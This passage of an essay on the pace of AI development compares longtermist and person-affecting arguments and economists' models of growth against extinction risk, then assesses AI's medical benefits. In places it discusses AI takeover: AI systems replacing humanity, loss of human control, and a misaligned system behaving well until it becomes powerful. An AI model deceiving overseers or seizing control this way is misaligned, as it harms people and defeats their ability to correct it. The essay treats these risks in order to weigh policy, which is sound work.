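Discounting can weaken the argument too. If a life counts for 1% less with each year further in the future, a life a thousand years from now counts for about 1/20,000 as much as one today. Most moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting because someone's date of birth seems a poor reason to care less about them.

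### Bringing the end closer

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord asks what humanity would gain if all progress, moral as well as technical, arrived a year sooner. He plots the value of human life at each moment, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Advancing progress moves the curve to the left, and whether this helps depends on whether the end of the curve also moves left.

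Here is a simple version in which humanity lasts five years by default and life gets better every year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | 15 |
| Progress a year ahead, same end date | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | – | 20 |
| Progress a year ahead, end a year sooner | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | – | 14 |
| Progress a year behind, end a year later | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 16 |

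If something outside human control ends humanity, such as the death of the sun, faster progress doesn't change the end date. Humanity then swaps a year at today's level for a year at the final, higher level. But if a technology destroys civilization soon after somebody invents it, faster progress brings the end forward, and humanity loses a year at today's level and gains nothing in return. Ord's shorter essay, *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), compares this loss to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

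If superintelligence would kill everyone whenever it arrived, a year's delay would therefore be worthwhile even if safety researchers learned nothing from it, since humanity would get another year. Few people think extinction is that certain, so it is more useful to compare the value of faster progress with the value of a better chance of survival. If the date of humanity's end is fixed, advancing progress by a time t adds about (w − v)t, where v is the value per year today and w is the value per year at the end. The length of the future does not appear in this formula, but a better chance of survival is worth more the longer the future would last. Ord calculates that, for a species that would otherwise last a million years, a one-year advance is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving near-term dangers. He thinks the improvement in survival is much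 easier to achieve.

Faster progress could also make the future longer, for example by protecting people from asteroids sooner. Ord would welcome a good argument of this kind, but notes that natural extinction risks are small and that technology seems to have created larger ones. He argues that the historical evidence accelerationists cite, that science and growth have made lives better, can't show whether further progress will bring humanity's end closer, though he does not conclude that progress is bad. AI also wouldn't advance everything equally, so its effect depends on whether it speeds up protective technologies more than dangerous ones.

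### If AI took humanity's place

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) accepts Bostrom's reasoning for an asteroid but not for AI. A large enough asteroid would leave the planet lifeless or barely habitable. AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably keep running, and they might build a civilization and settle the stars. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but the astronomical number of later lives could still exist, as AIs rather than humans.

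If that is right, the danger AI poses to existing people has to be weighed against what it could do for them. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. By Barnett's estimate, nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die during those ten years. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million people in expectation.

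Barnett had reached a similar conclusion in 2024. Only one of the three moral perspectives in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* clearly favored a long delay, and Barnett found it uncompelling. People who make this argument sometimes accuse their opponents of speciesism, a preference for humans just because they are human. They argue that every generation dies and leaves the world to successors with somewhat different values, so replacement by AI might not be much worse.

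Let r be the value of an AI civilization's future divided by the value of humanity's. An asteroid corresponds to r = 0, and an AI takeover loses a share 1 − r of the value an asteroid would destroy. Barnett's argument therefore works only if r is extremely close to 1, or higher. A commenter named Denkenberger argued under the essay that the two futures are very unlikely to have almost exactly the same value, so a takeover probably has enormous long-run effects, good or bad.

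There are reasons to expect a bad outcome if AI systems replace humanity, since those systems might have no valuable experiences or might suffer. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, is fairly hopeful about sentient AI but warns that a system could become very powerful without becoming more conscious. A civilization with no experiences would have no welfare, even if its technology were impressive. Barnett answers that biology isn't uniquely able to produce minds that matter. This may well be true, but it shows only that some computers could have valuable experiences, not that the systems that replaced humanity would.

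Their aims matter at least as much. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argued that most future value will come from agents who deliberately try to create it, not from side effects of economic production. Two agents could both want to create good experiences but disagree so much about what is good that, by one agent's standards, the other would create only a hundredth as much value with the same computing power. The commenter expected thoughtful humans to agree with one another more than with AI. Barnett replied that few humans are utilitarians, that AI trained on human writing will probably share many human moral concepts, and that an AI's happiness counts even if it pursues that happiness selfishly.

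Barnett's reply makes it hard to be confident that r is low. But an AI that had killed eight billion people would not be typical. Its willingness to kill them would be evidence that it cared little about the welfare of others, and a civilization with that attitude might treat its own members badly.

Some extinctions involving AI would also leave no successor. Toby Tremlett, another commenter under Barnett's essay, gives the example of people using AI to make a biological weapon. If the weapon killed everyone before AI could maintain itself, the power plants would fail and the computers would stop. Then r would be 0, as with the asteroid.

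Even someone who expects AI to be a worthy successor has a reason to delay handing over power. While people keep control, they can study AI minds and hand over power later if that seems right, but they can't reverse the decision once they have lost control. This reason is weaker if human institutions would never hand over power, however good the case.

### Effects that may wash out

Barnett also argues that nobody can credibly claim to know what an AI policy will do over billions of years, since experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty. Hardly anyone would support a devastating war because of its calculated benefits in the very distant future. Barnett therefore gives most weight to effects on people now living, which are easier to foresee.

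Extinction differs from housing policy because people can know that it is permanent without foreseeing the whole future. Ord argues more generally that existential catastrophes could happen soon and would be permanent, so preventing one has a lasting effect even if the details of later history can't be known.

Barnett has a good answer in the case of AI. Preventing a takeover today might only postpone the loss of human control, so humanity would gain a brief extra period rather than billions of years. Denkenberger replied that the stakes are still astronomical unless that loss is practically certain. Suppose a delay cuts the risk of takeover by one percentage point, humans who avoid takeover have a 1% chance of keeping control for good, and AI's future would be 10% less valuable than humanity's. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one part in 100,000 of the whole future. If that future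 lasts a billion years, the gain is worth a delay of 10,000 years, counting wasted starlight as the only loss from delay.

So a small chance that delay would help doesn't defeat the case for it, but uncertainty about whether it would raise or lower the risk might. A delay could let a more careless country take the lead. Suppose it has a 50.1% chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 49.9% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.002 × 0.0001, or two in ten million. That is 200 times the loss from a year of wasted starlight, so a strict follower of the impersonal view would still wait if waiting were otherwise safe. But it is 5,000 times too small to justify waiting if other dangers are as high as Carlsmith's figure. Among people now alive, the delay would save 1,600 lives in expectation, compared with 10 million deaths from a year's delay in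 the earlier example.

A short delay therefore does little harm on the impersonal view only if other existential risks are low, or if superintelligence would do little to reduce them. Otherwise, supporters of a delay need evidence that it would make AI safer, and the huge number of future people is not evidence of that.

Barnett's argument is also subject to this uncertainty. Charlie Guthmann, commenting on the essay, objected that people can't claim ignorance about the harms and then treat the benefits as guaranteed. Guthmann added that even if AI invented new drugs instantly, getting them approved would still take years. Barnett can reasonably trust predictions about the next few decades more than predictions about the next billion years, but the figure of a billion lives lost to a decade's delay is also a forecast.

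### Choosing a pace when unsure which view is right

Many people find both moral views partly convincing. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the person-affecting view is correct and a 40% chance that the impersonal view is. The simplest method is to act on the more likely view, which favors moving fairly quickly. But this method ignores how much is at stake if the other view is correct, and a small change in confidence could reverse the policy.

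Another method treats moral views like uncertain outcomes and multiplies each one's stakes by its probability. Suppose a further year's delay cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, after allowing for other dangers. Using the earlier numbers, the delay would save 8 million existing people in expectation and let 10 million die, a net loss of 2 million. On the impersonal view, it would save 10^27 lives. Even someone who gave that view only a 1% chance would count this as 10^25 lives and wait. This method favors the slowest pace, but the result can depend on a view that someone almost entirely rejects. It could instead favor speed if the same person gave some probability to the view that AI successors would be far better than humans.

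To stop the larger numbers from winning automatically, people can score every option from 0 to 100 on each view. These scores are invented:

| Pace | Person-affecting view | Impersonal view | Average, weighted 60:40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as possible | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| A delay of a few years | 80 | 70 | 76 |
| A delay of several decades | 0 | 100 | 40 |

The middle option wins here, as it does whenever the person's confidence in the person-affecting view is between about 27% and 78%. The weakness of this method is that the scores depend on which options are listed.

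A moral parliament can do better than averaging because its members can bargain. The members who speak for existing people mainly want cures soon, and those who speak for future generations mainly want a low risk when superintelligence arrives. They could agree to spend much more on ordinary medicine and on using current AI in hospitals, in return for slower development of frontier AI. Each side would give up something it cares about less. Each also tends to lose little by moving slightly away from its best option. Ord told the career advice organization 80,000 Hours that even utilitarians usually get diminishing returns from trying to optimize ever harder. The five-year wait in the rebuilt version of Bostrom's timing model is a compromise of this kind, since it leaves existing people very little worse off.

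## Economists' models of growth against catastrophe

Most of the calculations so far have compared lives saved with lives lost. AI could also make people much richer, and economists have built models to estimate how much extinction risk that wealth would justify. Their estimates range from almost none to more than 90%, largely because they make different assumptions about what extra money is worth to people who already have plenty.

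### Growth with a yearly risk of extinction

The best-known model is in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. AI makes consumption (what people spend on goods and services) grow at a rate g, but each year of using it brings a chance δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the total risk of extinction is

1 − e^(−δT)

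Society chooses T, then switches the AI off and keeps the consumption it has reached. To judge when to stop, Jones compares the growth from one more year with the lives it puts at risk. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If v is that ratio, another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

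δ · v < g

With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, people should keep developing AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. v rises as people get richer because their lives are better and they have less use for extra money.

Economists call the second effect diminishing marginal utility. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) illustrates it by remarking that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television. The parameter γ sets the strength of the effect. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

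Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's. If γ is 1, v = 6 + ln(c), which reaches 10 when c is e^4, or about 55. At 10% growth, consumption takes 40 years to reach that level, and the total risk over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If γ is 2, v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is only 1.57.

| γ | Consumption at the stopping point | Years of using AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
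| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, δ · v starts at 12%, which is more than the 10% growth, so people should never use the AI. Doubling the risk therefore changes the advice from 40 years of AI use to none, and Jones calls both risk figures completely made up.

The results change so sharply with γ because, when γ is above 1, consumption can improve a life only up to a limit. When γ is 2, the value of a year of life is proportional to 7 − 1/c. This is 6 for the average American today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better. Someone with today's consumption would therefore accept at most a one-in-seven risk of death in exchange for infinite wealth. Jones calculates a limit of half that, about 7%, because ordinary growth would eventually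 bring much of the improvement anyway.

This argument for caution is strong in rich countries but weaker for the poor. With γ at 2 and growth of 10%, the average American should accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7%. Someone who consumes half the American average should accept up to 4%, and someone who consumes twice the average only 0.8%. These figures assume that everyone's consumption would grow at the same rate, which depends on how widely companies and governments share the gains.

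### When AI also lengthens life

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk that AI kills everyone when people first adopt it. If they survive, AI either raises growth from 2% to 10% or immediately makes consumption infinite. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
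|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

For γ of 2 or 3, halving the death rate matters far more than infinite wealth. Extra years of life do not lose their value as extra consumption does, and they are in the same units as the risk of extinction. Jones starts with a death rate of 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy to 200 years. With his discounting, those lifetimes are worth about 50 and 67 years today. A gamble that halves the death rate but carries an extinction risk of r is then worth (1 − r) · 67, which equals 50 when r is 25%. Longer life alone therefore accounts for most of the 27% to 30% in the table.

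Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk toward zero if AI brings only wealth, as the argument from future generations would suggest. If AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because every later generation lives longer too. Part of that increase occurs because the model holds the birth rate constant, so longer lives also make the population grow faster. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

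The second model, like Bostrom's simple test, leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, so these limits are easy to misread as advice to launch. Jones acknowledges this omission and says such calculations apply once people can no longer lower the risk.

### What safety is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes AI will be developed and asks how much Americans should pay to make it safer. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person (0.01 × $10 million). That is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person, about $85,000. If the danger lies within the next 20 years, people could spread the cost and pay about 5% of GDP a year.

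Jones compares this with Covid-19. Americans cut back economic activity, losing nearly 4% of GDP, in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

The right amount to spend also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP each year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk lowers the best amount to 8.3%, while counting one future generation, equal in size to the present population, raises it to 29.5%.

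Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, again counting only people now alive. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

The case for spending 1% of GDP on safety is much stronger than the case for spending 8.1%, which for the United States is more than $2 trillion a year. Jones has no data on how well safety spending works, and researchers probably could not use that much money well at short notice.

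By the same reasoning, a delay in AI development that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $10,000 to each American, so it would be worthwhile if it cost them less than that in lost income. This calculation leaves out people who would die waiting for cures. If AI would prevent many deaths, counting them could easily reverse the result.

### Learning by waiting or by using

Jones treats the size of the risk as known. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that people learn over time whether a new technology is dangerous. Each sector of the economy can keep the old technology or switch to the new one, which improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, half the sectors using it cannot switch back.

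In one example, people initially believe there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Each year without one is weak evidence that none is coming, so their estimate falls to about 8% after 20 disaster-free years and 3% after 40. A sector should switch to the new technology when the extra output outweighs the expected loss from being stuck with it if it proves harmful.

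At first the new technology is no better than the old one and fear is at its highest, so there is little reason to switch. Later the benefits are larger and the fear is smaller. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, their formula gives these shares of the economy that should be using the new one:

| Years from the start | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
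|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the better technology should spread more slowly after the first two decades. One reason is that they assume a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The other is that faster growth puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of it. The result holds only if a disaster would destroy more than the technology produces. When the damage is smaller, faster growth favors faster adoption.

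Companies left alone would adopt the technology too early because they ignore much of the harm to others. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, with a separate rate for each sector. If that is impractical, a government could ban its use in the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough.

The decades in the table should not be applied to superintelligence. The model works only if growth stays below the discount rate, but the example uses a discount rate of 4% and Jones considers growth of 10%. The model also treats uneventful years as evidence of safety, but they would be weak evidence if a misaligned system would behave well until it was powerful.

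Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, questions the idea that people learn by waiting. If they discover harms only by using AI, they learn nothing by delaying. As an invented example, suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but also does damage of 4 in each if it is harmful, and a regulator thinks there is a 35% chance that it is. The expected net benefit of using it in the first period is 1 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.4, which seems to rule it out.

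But widespread use would reveal whether AI is harmful. There is a 65% chance that it proves harmless and brings another benefit of 1 in the second period, and if it proves harmful, the regulator can stop it. The expected total is −0.4 + 0.65 = 0.25, so even this pessimistic regulator should allow AI everywhere at once.

If adoption could not be reversed, the same regulator should allow none. A more optimistic regulator, who put the chance of harm at 20%, should start with two-thirds of full adoption and expand if no harm appeared. With no prospect of learning, the optimist would have allowed full adoption immediately. So when adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes optimists more careful, and it can lead moderately pessimistic regulators to allow a little adoption.

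Gans accepts that laboratory tests can find many dangers in advance, as they do with drugs. Such tests work less well when the effects depend on how people respond, as with chatbots in schools or a new algorithm on social media. This is a good argument for using existing models widely and watching what happens, but it does not apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

### Growing out of danger

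In Jones's models, a world without AI faces no risk of extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) instead assumes that stopping technological progress would be dangerous too, because humanity already has nuclear weapons and can engineer viruses.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that humanity must pass through a stage of technology with a 1% yearly risk of extinction before it reaches a safe one. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the risk falls to 22%. If progress stops halfway, the yearly risk continues until extinction eventually occurs. If no safe stage exists, extinction is eventually certain at any speed of progress. In this simple model, speeding up all progress never makes long-run survival less likely.

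Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that a safe stage is plausible because of diminishing marginal utility. As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and they have better lives to protect, so they give up more consumption for safety. Risk first rises with technology and then falls as people spend more to reduce it, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". In their main model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ, which measures how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption grows, is above 1.

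The benefit of hurrying is small in their simulation. With a γ of 1.5, growth of 2% and a present risk of about 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. If the leap carried a one-time risk of more than about 1.1%, it would do more harm than good.

The argument also needs safety measures to speed up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves on its own schedule and the risk at time t is

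A / (1 + t)²

where A is the level of dangerous technology. If A grows like the square root of time, the yearly risks add up to a finite total and humanity may survive. If A grows like time to the power of 1.5, they add up without limit and catastrophe is certain. Faster AI with no faster safety research resembles this case much more than it resembles a general speeding up.

Some danger may also come from inventing a technology rather than from living with it. If each invention carries a fixed risk no matter how quickly people reach it, hurrying brings the risk forward but leaves the total unchanged. Stopping before a dangerous invention would avoid its risk. But if a more careful approach would make the invention itself safer, hurrying increases the total risk.

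A newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good reason to reject permanent stagnation, but it is much less relevant to whether to delay one unusually dangerous technology while the rest of the economy keeps growing.

Wealth also makes people safer only if they can act on their wish for safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that the Kuznets curve assumes humans stay in charge and can coordinate. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier version of the model, a commenter argued that governments afraid of conquest will build dangerous technology however rich they are. Superintelligence could also arrive long before people are rich enough to become much more careful, since income takes 35 years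 to double at 2% growth.

### Speed limits and deadlines

Two papers from 2026 ask what rules a government should set when it knows less than it would like.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company that learns about its technology both by expanding it and by letting time pass. Expansion is irreversible, and waiting delays the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator, but it may ignore some of the harm to others or take too large a share of the gains.

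They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology can expand in each period and changes as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself, given what it knows. The company is free to expand more slowly. Because it wants to expand at least as much as the regulator does, it will hold back only if it knows something worrying or expects to learn more by waiting, and the regulator would want it to hold back for the same reasons.

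Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit, whatever the company knows and however skewed its incentives are within the model. Under slightly narrower conditions, it is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. Their result still holds if waiting gives people time to make the technology safer.

This supports the general form of Amodei's speed limit, especially his idea that an agency could lengthen the waiting period. But the theorem does not show whether the right wait is two weeks or two years. A regulator still needs its own estimates of the benefits and dangers to set the cap, and the ability to enforce it.

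Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can keep two promises at once. The first is that the risk of losing control of AI will stay below a ceiling of about 1% a month. The second is that no advance will come more than 12 months late, since a rival might otherwise take the lead.

The company divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. Without new safety knowledge, the final model's monthly risk would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times. Using all the company's computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The company has 30 months, because development would take 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet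 both the risk ceiling and the deadline.

Under Gan's best-studied policy, the company works only on safety for the first months and then follows its original development schedule, starting late. Computing power grows so quickly that, after a year's delay, the company can keep to that schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The rest can go to more safety research.

This policy requires safety research to be up to 21% more productive than the bare minimum. At that productivity, it cuts the total risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service, but this includes all the value from the first two years, which few companies could survive without outside money. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the version with the smallest loss to customers needs only 7.5 months of safety work at the start, and customers lose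 4.1% of the value.

These figures depend on judgments, including the 75% risk and the assumed productivity, which both come from the AI Futures Project. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. The model also assumes that more computing power improves safety, although safety may depend just as much on a small number of good researchers.

### The inputs behind the disagreement

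Nearly all of these results depend on the value of γ, which most economists think is above 1. A γ above 1 can support both stopping AI early and growing quickly. Jones's first model, with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's value of 1.5, gives about eight years of AI and a total risk of 8%, compared with a one-in-three risk when γ is 1. But in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a γ above 1 is also what makes people safer as they get richer, which favors faster growth.

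Even this effect depends on how economists count benefits. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives each unit of AI services the same weight at every date, and notes that growth would make safety more valuable if people cared less about extra consumption as they got richer.

Whether AI lengthens lives or only produces more goods matters at least as much. In Jones's second model, people with a γ of 2 or 3 should refuse the 8% risk left by Gan's policy if AI brings only 10% growth, but accept it if AI also halves the death rate and further delay would not make AI safer.

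The models also differ on where the danger comes from. If a technology endangers people for as long as it exists, a slowdown can increase the total risk by keeping them at a dangerous level of technology for longer. If the danger comes from each new advance, a slowdown adds no risk, and it helps if people use the time to make the next advance safer. Gan's model includes both kinds of danger, so a pause stops the danger from new advances but not the danger from existing technology.

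The models differ most over what makes AI safer. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn whether AI is dangerous by waiting, while in Gans's they learn by using it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, wealth pays for protection, and in Gan's, safety research makes AI safer. Each mechanism leads to a different pace, and the economists mostly assume the mechanism rather than measure it. Better evidence on how much a year of safety research reduces the danger would probably settle more of the dispute than a better estimate of γ.

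## How large the benefits are, and whether they need the most advanced AI

The economists' models and Bostrom's timing model assume large benefits that AI has not yet delivered. If AI delivers much less, or if something other than AI determines when patients get new treatments, delaying the most advanced AI by a year does less harm than these models imply.

### Amodei's forecast

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, and he lists the results this might bring. He expects that doctors could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases. Cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95% or more, most mental illness could become curable, and people could live to 150. Alzheimer's would become preventable, though existing damage might be very hard to reverse. He admits that he used no rigorous method and will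 almost certainly be wrong about the details.

The 5 to 10 years in that essay begin when powerful AI arrives, which Amodei thought could happen as early as 2026. If it did, he estimated that the whole list might come true 7 to 12 years after he wrote it, between 2031 and 2036. His September 2026 forecast of cures within 5 to 10 years gives the same dates, but he now seems to assume that powerful AI is here or nearly here.

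Amodei treats intelligence as one input among several, as economists treat labor or capital. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory may gain little from more intelligence if it is short of something else. In biology, good data and time are scarce. Amodei still expects large gains because he imagines AI doing a biologist's whole job, including choosing experiments and inventing new instruments, not just analyzing data that other people collected. Such a system could also find ways around the shortages, for example by developing a test on cells that replaces months of work on animals.

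Parts of his list go further than his evidence supports. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100 years, short of the 95% on his list. He also calls a lifespan of 150 "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. But most of that gain came, as he acknowledges, from saving children, which doesn't slow aging.

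### Why faster AI may not mean faster cures

The main objection is that discovery is only part of the work. A new drug has to pass three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work, and phase 3 compares it with the alternatives in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists pass rates of about 70%, 33%, and 25% to 30% for the three phases, so only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter trials get through all three. Regulators then review the results, and factories have to make the drug.

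Let D be the years that discovery takes without AI, T the years for everything afterwards, and s the factor by which AI speeds up discovery. The time from starting work to treating patients is

D/s + T

Suppose, for illustration, that D is 4 years and T is 8. A model that makes discovery ten times faster cuts the total from 12 years to 8.4. One that makes it twenty times faster cuts the total to 8.2, saving only ten more weeks. If the better model comes a year late, patients wait at most ten weeks longer for any drug that the older model could also have found.

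But the older model may be unable to find some cures. Patients then have to wait for the better model and then for the trials, so if the model comes a year late, the cure does too, however long the trials take. People who make the bottleneck argument often miss that slow trials postpone every benefit but don't by themselves make a delay in AI less harmful. The delay does less harm if existing models could have found the cure, or if new drugs would have had to queue for trials anyway.

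There are signs of such a queue. Generate Biomedicines used AI to optimize an antibody for severe asthma and began treating patients in two phase 3 trials in January 2026. Each trial needs 786 people, and the company expects to finish enrolling them only in the first half of 2028. A better model for designing antibodies would not increase the number of asthma patients willing to join a trial, though AI might help to find them. Governments could also use a year of slower AI development to speed up trials, which would help every later drug.

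Amodei replies that trials are slow mostly because most new drugs barely work. Weak drugs slow trials partly because the number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Regulators approved Covid-19 vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He expects AI to find treatments with effects so large that the whole process takes about a year.

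The psoriasis pill zasocitinib is a useful test case. In its two main trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11% to 13% on a placebo. In a direct comparison described in pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, against 14% for a rival pill. These effects are large, but the company Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, and the FDA will decide on it in mid-March 2027.

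Safety explains some of those seven years. Takeda, which now owns the drug, tested it in nearly 3,000 patients. If none of 3,000 people has a particular side effect, doctors can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000. A more effective drug would need just as many patients to rule out side effects to that level. People with a deadly cancer will accept more uncertainty than people with a skin disease, so Amodei's reply is stronger for the illnesses that kill most quickly. It is weakest for aging, where a treatment might take decades to show its effect. He hopes for reliable measures of aging that would reveal the effect sooner.

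### AI's record in medicine

As of October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered. Zasocitinib is the closest, but it is doubtful whether it should be called AI-discovered. Nimbus used both machine learning and physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and its head of research says he would not use the term "first AI-approved drug".

Rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs, has a better claim, because the company Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the protein to target and the molecule that blocks it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company took about 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing a candidate for further testing. In the first trial in patients, described in *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, researchers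 in China randomly assigned 71 adults to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by 98.4 milliliters in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 milliliters in the placebo group. This is promising, but each group had only about 18 people.

The phase 3 trial began in September 2026, with about 320 patients planned. Its main results are due in October 2029, and one of its lead investigators expects approval three to four years after the start if all goes well. The last stage alone will therefore take at least twice as long as the discovery work.

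Other candidates have failed. A drug that Verge Genomics found with AI for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get past an early trial. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that AI drugs have tended to do better than others in phase 1 but may lose that advantage later. One possible explanation is that AI has become good at designing safe, predictable molecules, which helps in phase 1, but not yet at working out which biological process causes a disease, which phase 2 tests.

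AI can also help patients without any new drug, by improving the care they get now. The best recent evidence comes from a randomized trial at Penda Health's primary care clinics in Kenya, described in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). The trial tested AI Consult, a program that reads a clinician's notes and warns of possible mistakes, and covered nearly 10,000 visits at 16 clinics. One clinician credits the tool with helping her find a baby's heart defect she would have missed. But overall, the trial found no benefit over standard care (Pkhakadze, 2026, *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Shows No Benefit Over Standard Care*).

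If the tool prevented one serious mistake in every 1,000 visits, that would be about five patients in the half of the trial that used it, too few to stand out. Over millions of visits, it would be thousands. Still, these results don't show that hospitals could already save many lives with today's models.

### Mathematics, proteins and software

AI's clearest successes are in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, cites OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that AI is already speeding up research.

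Mathematics needs no clinical trials, and a computer can check a proof in hours. Intelligence was therefore nearly the only thing limiting progress, so Amodei's framework would predict fast progress there. The mathematical results are little evidence of how soon patients will benefit, but they make it more believable that a better model could find cures that earlier ones would miss, because people and earlier models had both failed to solve these problems.

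Biology falls in between, since a laboratory can test a protein in weeks. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins with only reasoning and code. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets in the body. Specialized models then supplied the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and selected which designs to test. The company Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their target. More than half of those 35 bound to the same target, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report.

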